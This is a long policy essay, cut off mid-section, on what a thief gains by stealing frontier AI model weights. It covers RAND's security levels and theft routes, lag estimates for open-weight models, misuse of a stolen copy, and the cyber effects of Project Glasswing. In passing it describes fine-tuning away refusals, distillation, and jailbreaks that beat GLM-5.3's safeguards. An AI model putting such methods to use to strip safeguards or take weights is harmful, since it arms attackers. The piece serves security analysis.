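# Stolen frontier AI weights: a copy that loses value, or the means to build the next model

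## What does a thief get by copying a frontier model's weights?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Its weights are a file of numbers that a company spends hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, but a computer can copy them like any other file. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew up a ranking with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. They ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets first. It is much less clear how much a rival state or company would gain from such a theft, which depends largely on what the file contains and what it leaves out.

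### Weights, training and inference

Current frontier models are neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple units. Every connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence which more than 100 experts helped to guide, describes how training sets these weights. The model processes an example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the output. Repeating this over billions or trillions of examples produces a model that can write software or answer a chemistry question.

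Training has two stages. Pre-training gives the model a broad base from an enormous and varied body of text, images or audio, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly with selected examples of good work and partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training needs less computing but a lot of skilled labour.

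Inference is running the finished model to get work out of it. The weights no longer change. Given a question, the computer does one long series of multiplications to produce each fragment of the answer.

Training a frontier model costs far more than using it to produce an answer. In its report on securing model weights, RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. About four tokens make three words, so the money that trained GPT-4 would have paid for at least 15.6 trillion tokens of output, or nearly 12 trillion words. Training costs more because it has to work through the whole body of examples and correct the weights as it goes, while a single answer needs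 only the computing for that answer. The developer pays for training once, and every copy of the file carries the full result.

These are 2024 figures, and they describe a model that answers straight away. Many newer models first work through long intermediate steps, which Bengio and colleagues note takes more computing when the model is used. Running a hundred thousand copies at once also takes far more computing than running one. Stealing the weights can still save a thief a great deal of money. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might respond to AI-related threats, includes the theft of weights among its scenarios and puts the cost of using a stolen model, in some cases, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it.

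Besides the weights, RAND says, a thief needs the model's architecture and enough compute (chips and running time) for inference. The architecture is the plan of layers and connections that determines where each weight belongs. RAND considers it harder to protect than the weights because it is much smaller, many employees need to know it, and an engineer can memorize it. A thief might even work it out from the structure of the weights. So it seems reasonable to assume that a competent thief with some chips ends up with a working model.

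### What the holder of a copy can do at once

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. There is a good deal of evidence about what people do with these open-weight models, and it is a fair guide to what a thief could do with a stolen one.

A thief who copies the weights can run the model unobserved. A developer that sells access over the internet can look at requests, block some of them and close accounts, but it can do none of this when the thief runs the model on their own machines. A thief who copies only the weights also leaves behind any filters that run outside the model, such as software that screens inputs and outputs for harmful content.

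Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, since post-training also teaches a model to refuse certain requests. A thief can remove these by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. Bengio and colleagues cite many studies in which researchers undid safety training this way. The best defence they report is removing dangerous material from the training data, which can be ten times more effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. This helps against someone who wants a recipe for a pathogen, but not much against a state that wants a model that programs well, because the developer gave the model that ability on purpose.

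The same technique lets the holder adapt the model to their own purposes. Users of open-weight models have tuned them for legal drafting, medical notes and languages with little written material. A ministry or a company could do the same with its own documents and software, and skip the expensive stage of training.

The developer cannot recall the copy. Experience with open-weight models has shown that deleting a model from one server leaves the copies on others. But the thief does not get the developer's later fixes and improvements, so the stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief can improve it. The file also lacks the rest of the product, such as the search tools and the software that lets a model plan and carry out long tasks. The thief has to build those or find substitutes.

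### Where the file sits in the development pipeline

To improve the model, the thief needs some version of what the developer used to make it. The development pipeline is everything that turns one model into a better one:

- Methods, also called algorithmic insights or algorithmic secrets, are the design and training knowledge that makes models better or cheaper to train.
- Code puts the methods to work, from preparing the data to keeping a training run going across thousands of chips.
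- Data are the examples from which the model learns, which developers collect, clean and increasingly generate by machine.
- Compute covers the chips and running time for training, for experiments and for using the models.
- Researchers and engineers decide what to try next, and they remember what has already failed.
- AI that does research is the newest part, and it takes on some of the work of those researchers.

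A thief who copies the weights gets the end product of training. RAND chose to focus on weights because they are the one asset that combines the compute, the data and the improvements in method, and anyone who wanted to reproduce them without stealing them would need all three. Stealing the weights does not give the thief those ingredients. The file contains no training code and no record of abandoned experiments, and it comes with no chips.

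However, if the stolen model is good at AI research, it is part of the pipeline as well as a product of it.

### How well the file is protected

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials, and compiled 38 ways of getting at a model's weights. Some are routine, like guessing passwords or attacking outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before it reaches the data centre, and armed break-in. The list also includes distillation, which imitates a model by training another on its outputs, without accessing the weights. RAND used this material to define five security levels according to which attackers a system can probably keep out.

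| Level | What a system at this level can probably stop | Who mounts such attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Professional hackers, and capable groups with no special interest in the target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
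| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, which can run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | The strongest states, with a team that tailors its work to one target |

The size of a frontier model's weights helps the defender, because an intruder has to move terabytes of data without anyone noticing. At SL4, RAND recommends hardware that caps how fast data can leave where the weights are stored. If the cap were one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to get out. At SL3, the measures mostly concern people. Few employees have access, and those who do work through software that makes copying difficult.

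Protection varies by company. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders (SL3), while others have made no public commitment. Research they cite suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Some improvements could come quickly, but securing the facilities and the hardware supply chain would probably take years. Even a company that fully meets an SL3 commitment has not promised protection against a determined state, the thief that matters most for the strategic question.

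### The public record of thefts and leaks

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND wrote in 2024 that one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked beyond recall, but neither leak required breaking into the developer. The models were one from Meta, leaked in 2023, and one from Mistral, leaked in 2024. Meta had already given the file to approved researchers, and Mistral had given it to an early customer. Someone who had the file, or got it from someone who did, then passed it on. These leaks show how quickly a copy spreads, but we can learn very little from them about how hard it is to take weights from a developer that shares them with nobody.

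In 2026 criminals reached model weights in at least one break-in, at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers and provides tools for training them. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two incidents. Fireworks discovered the first on October 6 and traced it to a well-known criminal group with financial motives. In the second, intruders attacked an outside cloud provider on October 23 and used it the next day to reach Fireworks' development machines. For a limited set of accounts, the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to the company, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), from the Chinese outlet DoNews, lists unfinished model weights belonging to a small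 number of customers.

None of these accounts names a frontier model among the files. A customer's half-trained model is far from a leading developer's finished flagship, so I would not count the case as the first theft of frontier weights.

Weights also sit on the machines of hosting companies and their suppliers, and a thief can target the least secure of these.

The intruders at Fireworks seem to have been after access tokens rather than weights, based on 杨's reporting. These tokens are the digital keys that let a customer use a model, and criminals resell them while the victim pays the bill. Greig recounts that investigators at Google have seen such fraud run up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. The victim can end the fraud by cancelling the token, but there is no similar way to revoke a copy of the weights.

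The lack of a confirmed frontier theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Criminals would probably try to sell or publish a stolen model, which would attract attention, but a state would have strong reason to keep the theft secret and use the model.

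### Two views of what the copy is worth

On one view, a stolen model loses its strategic value within months because the original developer and its competitors keep producing better ones.

On the other view, a model that can do AI research differs from other stolen models because the thief can use it to build its successors. The copy may become outdated as fast as any other model, but by then the thief has a better one, and the victim's lead could be gone.

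## How long does a stolen model stay ahead of what the thief already has?

Anyone able to steal and run a frontier model already has another model, either one they trained or an open-weight model they downloaded. The stolen copy is worth only what it adds to that alternative, and it adds less as the alternative improves because the copy stays as it was on the day of the theft. This is the core of the depreciation argument, which holds that a stolen model loses its strategic value within months.

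### The depreciation argument

A stolen model can lose its advantage without getting any worse. A model that could find software flaws in April can still find them in December, but if the thief can download another model that does the same by then, the theft no longer gains them anything. Some dangerous uses need only a model that is good enough, but in a contest between states or companies, how the model compares with others matters a great deal.

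Uren (2026) similarly argues, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that advances in freely available models have made the debate over restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview moot. Anthropic, its American developer, had given only selected organisations access to the model, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. If Uren is right, a thief would also gain little by stealing such a model, because comparable ones would soon be free.

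A lot of work does not need the best model, which also supports the argument. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that businesses use cheap models for routine coding, summaries and customer service, and keep the expensive ones for their hardest problems. The five most used models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for access to AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight. One investor expected such models eventually to handle 95% of companies' queries. A stolen frontier model would add almost nothing for that kind of work, even on the first day. But businesses care about price, and a state that goes to the trouble of stealing a model probably wants it for the hardest problems.

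### The window of advantage

The public frontier is the best model that anyone can buy access to at a given time. Suppose the thief's best alternative trails it by P months, so that the alternative will match today's public frontier in P months. Suppose also that the stolen model is u months ahead of the public frontier on the day of the theft. For a model already on sale, u is zero.

The public frontier reaches the level of the stolen model u months after the theft, and the thief's alternative gets there P months later. So the copy stops being ahead P + u months after the theft. But the thief cannot use it from the first day, because it takes time to set up the chips and build the software around the model. This integration delay, d months, comes off the total:

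window of advantage = P + u − d

If the result is zero or less, the copy is out of date before the thief has it working. With an integration delay of one month, the windows are:

| How far the thief's alternative trails (P) | Stolen model already public (u = 0) | Stolen model four months ahead of the public frontier (u = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | 6 months | 10 months |
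| 24 months | 23 months | 27 months |

If integration takes one month, a thief who is three months behind gets a two-month advantage from stealing a publicly released model. If integration takes three months, that thief gets no advantage. The same delay matters much less to a thief who is 24 months behind, whose advantage falls from 23 months to 21. With one month of integration, stealing an unreleased model instead triples the closer thief's advantage but lengthens the more distant thief's by only about a sixth.

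The difference is larger still if we count how far ahead the copy is as well as for how long. On its first working day the copy is P + u − d months ahead of the alternative, which is also the length of the window, and this lead shrinks by a month every month. If every month of progress is worth the same, the total benefit is half the square of the window. A 23-month window is therefore worth about 130 times as much as a 2-month window, although it is only 11.5 times as long. So the depreciation argument is strong when the thief is a close follower but weak when the thief is far behind.

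However, few thieves have to be far behind the frontier. Anyone with enough chips to run a stolen frontier model can probably run the best open-weight model too, so for general work P should not be much larger than the lag of open-weight models. A 24-month lag would occur only for an ability that open-weight models lack, or if developers had stopped publishing strong models.

### How far behind the alternatives are

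Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. The measure was a combined index of test scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to match or beat its score and counted the days between the two. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model at the time, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

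When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by a day every day, because no better open-weight model came out. So P goes up and down. A thief gains most by stealing just before a long gap between open-weight releases, if they can guess when one will start.

Averages over longer periods are a little higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026 on its index, which combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. At the pace of closed models, that means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can, which is a real advantage but probably not a decisive one.

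The lag can be much longer for a particular ability, and cyberattack is the best-measured case. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short security tasks and some longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, but on the 32-step attack it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and it cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked security skill or because it could not keep a long plan going.

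An overall index can hide a large gap in a particular ability, as it did with Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, and Axios described it as a rival to the top American models on key benchmarks (standard tests). The same month, Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that it scored 32.2% on cyberattack ability in a British and American evaluation, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. A thief who wanted a model for hacking would have been much further behind in July than the general index suggests, and so would have had more to gain from stealing one.

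By the autumn a stronger open-weight model was available, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. The lag also varies outside security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

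Chinese developers matter most to the strategic debate because China is the rival American officials and companies usually have in mind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Each side has some interest in its own estimate, but they also used different tests.

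P is between three and ten months in most of these estimates. In that range, a thief who needs one month to integrate a stolen model that is already public gets an advantage of two to nine months.

P may be so small partly because Chinese developers already take a good deal from American models without stealing weights. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts that Anthropic accused three of them of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could then use to train their own models. It is hard to know how much this helped them. But if it helped a lot and American companies manage to stop it, Chinese models could fall further behind, and stolen weights would become more valuable to Chinese developers.

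### Why these lags can mislead

The measured lag depends partly on the test. *How far behind are open models* compares open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, using results up to about spring 2026, and puts the lag at four to six months on benchmarks with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. This is probably because developers of open-weight models train on the public questions or very similar ones. The paper also suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the lag on real work is larger still, because the big closed developers have more customers and more varied data. Some of the difference between public and private benchmarks may also come from how the models are run. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can make a model look worse than it is.

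The measured lag also depends on how one counts, because progress comes in jumps. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two frontier models. One can count from the weaker model, count from the stronger one, or fit smooth lines to the scores and compare the lines. Raschka counts from the first closed model that equals or beats the open one. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, describes counting from the closed model that the open one has just surpassed, which gives a longer lag.

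The choice of method can change the estimate by more than three months. On the index used by Epoch AI, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight months behind counting from GPT-5. A straight line between the two gives nearly seven. After subtracting a one-month integration delay, the window ranges from four months to more than seven, depending on the method. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both other models.

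Another problem with using these numbers in the formula is that they all measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open-weight model. A thief needs to know how long the alternatives will take to catch up with the model just stolen. The two figures agree only if the lag is stable. A thief will also tend to choose an unusually good model, which may take longer than average to match.

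It is unclear whether the lag between open-weight and closed models is shrinking, growing or stable, so I would not base a security policy on its trend. AISI's measure of the lag on cyber tasks fell from six to ten months for most of 2025 to four to seven in 2026. Mozilla found that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones, and if this continued the open models would eventually catch up. But *How far behind are open models* found that the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, and Epoch AI reported an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

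### Stolen weights as merchandise

The depreciation argument is especially strong against someone who steals a model to sell it. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that another state might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, but doubts that they are worth much. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, the buyer could soon download most of what it paid for. The buyer would also struggle to earn the money back by selling access to the model. A country like Russia lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices, and if the stolen model was unreleased, its developer could release its own best model and undercut the thief. Banerjee adds that the weights reveal little about how the developer trained the model.

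If P is three months and integration takes one month, a buyer who pays $100 million for a public model gets two months of advantage, at $50 million a month. The monthly cost rises if the sale takes time, because the model loses value while the two sides negotiate and during any testing the buyer wants to do before paying.

This argument seems right to me for a public model and a buyer with general needs. It is less convincing when the buyer wants an ability in which open-weight models are far behind, as they were in hacking in July 2026. It also does not apply to a state that steals a model to use rather than to sell.

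### Unreleased models

A thief could steal a model that has not been released. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, argues that these models are the real target. They include future products still in testing and specialised models for AI research that their developers may never sell.

This raises u in the formula, and the size of u depends on when the theft happens. A thief who copies a model on the day its training ends benefits from the whole period before release, but that benefit falls to zero by release day. The public frontier also includes every other company's models, so a developer can keep a model secret for months and still lose most of its lead if a competitor releases something similar.

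Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case because Anthropic announced it in April 2026 without putting it on general sale. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete cyberattacks on its own. A thief who had copied Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement and needed a month to get it running would have had about four months before a model with this kind of ability was free to download. The lead may have lasted longer, since GLM-5.3 may be less capable than Mythos Preview. But withholding Mythos Preview may not have kept it far ahead of the best publicly available models. AISI counts both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the month Mythos Preview was announced, among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has observed.

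Mythos Preview must have existed inside Anthropic for some time before the announcement, and a thief who stole it then would have had a longer lead. It is very hard for outsiders to know how much longer. Raschka warns that developers may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private models, and The Cipher Brief gives no figure for the internal lead. The four months in the table are an illustrative assumption.

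The thief may have unreleased models too. Almost all the lags above compare one released model with another, but if a Chinese developer steals an American model, we should compare it with the best model that developer has, released or not. If that model is two months ahead of anything the developer has released, P and the window are both two months shorter. American companies' unreleased models are probably further ahead of their released ones than Chinese companies' are, since American companies have more compute and at least one has deliberately held back a model, but the public evidence does not settle this.

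### If the thief only uses the model

Unreleased models weaken the depreciation argument but don't defeat it. Even with u at four months, a thief who is three months behind gets half a year of advantage. By the end of that time, the thief's own models have caught up with the stolen copy, but the thief is three months behind the public frontier, as before the theft.

The formula assumes that the thief doesn't use the stolen model to build others, so the thief's other models improve as fast as they would have without the theft. Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that makes AI research much faster, and sees decent value in stealing it. In one example from the post, a future model speeds up its developer's research fivefold, and a country that steals it could get the same speed-up and jump ahead.

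In that case the length of the window would be a bad measure of what the thief gained. If the stolen model helps the thief build a better one in two months, the copy is out of date by then, and the formula would give a small gain.

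## Which uses of a stolen model survive its falling behind?

The window of advantage is how long a stolen model stays better than anything else the thief could use. For some purposes, though, the thief only needs a model that is capable enough for the task.

*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND and worked on its report about securing weights. Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models arrives. Nevo answered that it depends on what the thief wants. In competition between countries, it matters that better models exist, although a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. Nevo worried more about someone using a model "to do something terrible", and a model that can do that can still do it after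 its developer has built a better one.

The estimate of "years" now looks too high, since open-weight models were only three to ten months behind on most measures in 2026. The second half of the answer seems right about what the model can do. But it doesn't show how much the theft contributed, because the thief might soon have had the same ability without stealing anything.

### Being ahead and being good enough

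The value of some uses depends on how the stolen model compares with the models other people have. Selling access is one, because customers can switch to a better or cheaper model. The same is mostly true of military and economic competition. If two states both use AI to plan operations or design weapons, the one with the better model has the advantage, so a stolen copy helps less as the other state's models improve.

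Other uses need a fixed level of ability, which progress elsewhere doesn't raise. A pathogen does not become harder to make when a company releases a new model. A government that wants to read its citizens' messages to identify its critics needs a model that can understand the messages, whether or not a foreign company has a better one.

Even when a use depends on the stolen model being ahead of others, its results can last after the model falls behind. A state that uses a stolen model to copy another government's files keeps the files after the model is out of date.

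However, a stolen model can stay good enough for a threshold use for years without the theft being worth much. Surveillance is probably an example, because sorting messages is fairly routine work for a language model and a free open-weight model may already be good enough. The harder problem is finding the chips to run a model on millions of conversations, and a newer, smaller free model could well do the work more cheaply than a stolen flagship model.

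### Misuse without the developer's safeguards

A theft could matter more in biology, where the developer's safeguards may be all that stops a capable model from helping someone who intends harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

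A thief can train the refusals out of a stolen copy. In AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), Ladish says this works because safety training mostly teaches a model not to show a behaviour and leaves what it learned earlier in place.

Someone who wants forbidden help can't rely on buying access to the best closed model, because its developer may refuse the request or close the account. Their realistic alternative to a stolen model is an open-weight one, and some of these have very weak safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques for getting past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, worked between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. So for misuse, a stolen model stops adding anything once a free model has the same dangerous ability, even if closed models are far ahead by then.

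Open-weight models could take longer to catch up with a stolen model in biology than the general lag suggests. Their developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, and if they all did so, open-weight models might overtake the stolen one at everything except biology. But if the stolen model's developer had removed the same material before training, the thief would get a model without the ability they wanted.

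### How much earlier the danger arrives

For a threshold harm, a theft brings forward the date at which someone gets the ability. Suppose open-weight models cross the threshold L months after the first closed model does, and the theft happens m months after that first crossing. With an integration delay of d months:

months brought forward = L − m − d

If L is seven months, the upper end of Barry's estimate for cyber ability, and integration takes one month, a thief who steals the first capable model on the day it crosses the threshold gains six months. The same theft gains two months if it happens four months later, and nothing if it happens six months later. The thief may by then be able to steal a much stronger model, but the extra strength doesn't help for this purpose.

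The 2025 models show how quickly a stolen model's advantage can run out. If any of them crossed the threshold for helping novices, and open-weight models followed with roughly their usual lag, free models could offer the same help by late 2026. A theft in December 2026 would then add nothing at that level of ability. This is far from certain, because failing to rule out that a model crossed the threshold doesn't show that it did, and general test scores are weak evidence of ability in biology.

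The harm from the extra months depends on what defenders would have done with them. Say they need five months from the first crossing to prepare, for example by improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Without a theft, they finish two months before the free model arrives. With a theft on the first day, the thief has a working model after one month and faces unprepared defenders for four. If preparation takes two years instead, the free model leaves defenders exposed for 17 months anyway, and the theft lengthens that to 23. The theft adds more months in the second case, but in the first case all of the exposure comes from the theft.

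In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that cyberattacks begin with soft targets and escalate, so people can see the danger growing. He thinks biology is closer to all-or-nothing, because a pathogen either can sustain a pandemic or can't. If he is right, defenders can't wait for a first biological incident before they start preparing, and losing even a few months could be very harmful.

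Who steals the model also matters. A state that keeps its copy secret adds only one holder of the ability, and its weapons scientists probably need a model's help less than novices do. Nevo's worry applies more to a criminal group, or to a state that later loses control of the file, since the file can be stolen again from anyone who holds it.

### Cyberattack

Hacking has features of both kinds of use. An old model can still find the flaws it could find before, but an attacker can only use those that haven't been fixed. A program's maintainers are looking for flaws too, and once they fix one and users install the fix, the model's ability to find it no longer helps an attacker. Defenders don't always need a frontier model to find flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers without such models could already find many of the flaws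 that Mythos was finding.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in effect tested what defenders can do with a head start. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to the model for defensive work. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations joined on June 2. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The launch partners therefore had nearly five months before anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability.

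In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) measured what they did with that time and the month after it. Mosk used the public record of software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) to compare the 12 partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic bars Chinese firms from its models, so none of them could join the project. Mosk compared growth in disclosures rather than totals because the Glasswing firms publish far more flaws to begin with.

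Disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. The Glasswing firms had published an average of 29 vulnerabilities per firm each month, and access added about 36. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. Most of the increase doesn't appear to be a backlog of flaws the firms already knew about. The median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws the average firm credited to its own staff rose from about four a month to 32. The firms also took no longer to fix flaws that outsiders reported.

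The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimated increase was only about 40% when the comparison group was 26 large non-Chinese companies. That comparison stops in May, before the project expanded, so it may miss much of the effect. But those companies could use good American models unavailable to the Chinese firms, which may account for some of the difference.

The evidence on attacks is weaker. Relative to Chinese firms, the share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds of its earlier level of 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. The flaws added to the total were mostly ones that attackers weren't using, which lowers the share without preventing attacks. Mosk points out that any real reduction should take time to appear, since most of the exploits attackers used in those months probably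 predate the project. The data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

### How long the old model stays useful to an attacker

Publishing a fix does not protect anyone who hasn't installed it. Mosk could see when software makers released fixes but not when users installed them, so the study doesn't directly measure how secure people's software was. Many users are slow to update, and a published fix can help an attacker by showing where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could use this information against six recent versions of the Firefox browser before the fixes reached users, though it failed against Google's Chrome. An old model could therefore remain useful for a long time against organisations that update late, even after losing most of its value against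 those that update quickly.

Defenders may also have a long backlog of unfixed flaws. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate is about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 would take 21 months, far longer than the head start. The comparison is rough, since other organisations were also working through the 10,000. Still, it suggests that a thief with the same model could have found many flaws that defenders knew about but had not yet fixed.

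A theft would have given attackers Mythos Preview, which they did not have during the study. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers a more extreme case, in which the weights became public in April. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that this would have brought more incidents but looked like "an acceleration" rather than "a step change in risk", because little seemed to have happened in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. Others had expected a disaster. By the end of October, after a wave of critical vulnerabilities known as Black October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it.

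The aftermath of GLM-5.3 is weak evidence of what an April leak would have done, though. By the time its weights were public, defenders had spent nearly five months using a comparable model to find and fix flaws, work they had barely started in April. We would expect a quiet September if that head start worked, so the quiet doesn't show that the head start was unnecessary. A secret theft by one state would have armed fewer attackers than a leak, but it could have gone unnoticed while the state chose its targets.

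A more pessimistic argument, published in Lawfare, is that efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors cannot succeed and governments should concentrate on better defences. The first claim may be true over several years, but defences take time to build, and protecting the weights is one way to gain that time.

A thief could also use the model defensively. Project Glasswing left out Chinese and Russian companies, so a Chinese state agency that stole Mythos Preview in April could have used it to find flaws in Chinese software and have them fixed, including some that foreign intelligence services might have been exploiting. Those repairs would last long after better models appeared.

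## What does the thief still lack for building the next model?

A stolen model falls behind unless the thief can improve it or build a better one, and either job takes a development pipeline. Some possible thieves already have a good one. DeepSeek and Moonshot train models that trail the frontier by months, so they have working training code, plenty of data and experienced researchers. A thief like that still lacks whatever parts of the victim's pipeline are better than its own and can't be recovered from the weights.

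### What the weights reveal

A thief can read the model's architecture from the stolen file, because the sizes and arrangement of its tables of numbers show how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how they connect. Banerjee thinks a thief learns "not much else". But Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of how to protect AI methods, that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind a model. These views may be close, because some innovations are changes to the architecture, which a thief could read from the file.

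A thief can't learn from the file which mix of text the developer used, in what order, or how fast the developer let the weights change. Training makes a huge number of small adjustments to the weights, and the file holds only the result. Many different sequences of adjustments could lead to a similar model, so the thief can't work back from the result to the steps.

The thief also lacks the practice environments, which are the tasks a model is trained on during reinforcement learning. One such task might be a broken program with an automatic check for whether the repair works. The stolen model has the skills it learned from these tasks, but the thief doesn't get the tasks themselves and can't train another model on them.

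The record of failed experiments may be the most expensive thing the thief lacks. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware, about 90 times as much. That hardware also trains other models and serves customers, so the ratio overstates the cost of the research behind V3. Still, a developer spends a lot to find out what doesn't work, and a thief who has only the weights may have to pay to repeat the same experiments.

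The weights could contain much more if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. Banerjee suggests that the thief could then get trade secrets by asking the model for them. A reader replied under the post that current frontier models probably weren't trained on such secrets, and that a thief might not be able to extract them even if they were. It is hard to tell from outside who is right. Training a model on the company's own code makes it more useful to the company's engineers, but the company can get much of the same benefit by letting the model look up files while it works, which doesn't add them to the weights.

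### What a thief can do with the file alone

Fine-tuning is the cheapest option, but it mostly redirects abilities the model already has, so a small set of examples is unlikely to turn the stolen model into a next-generation model.

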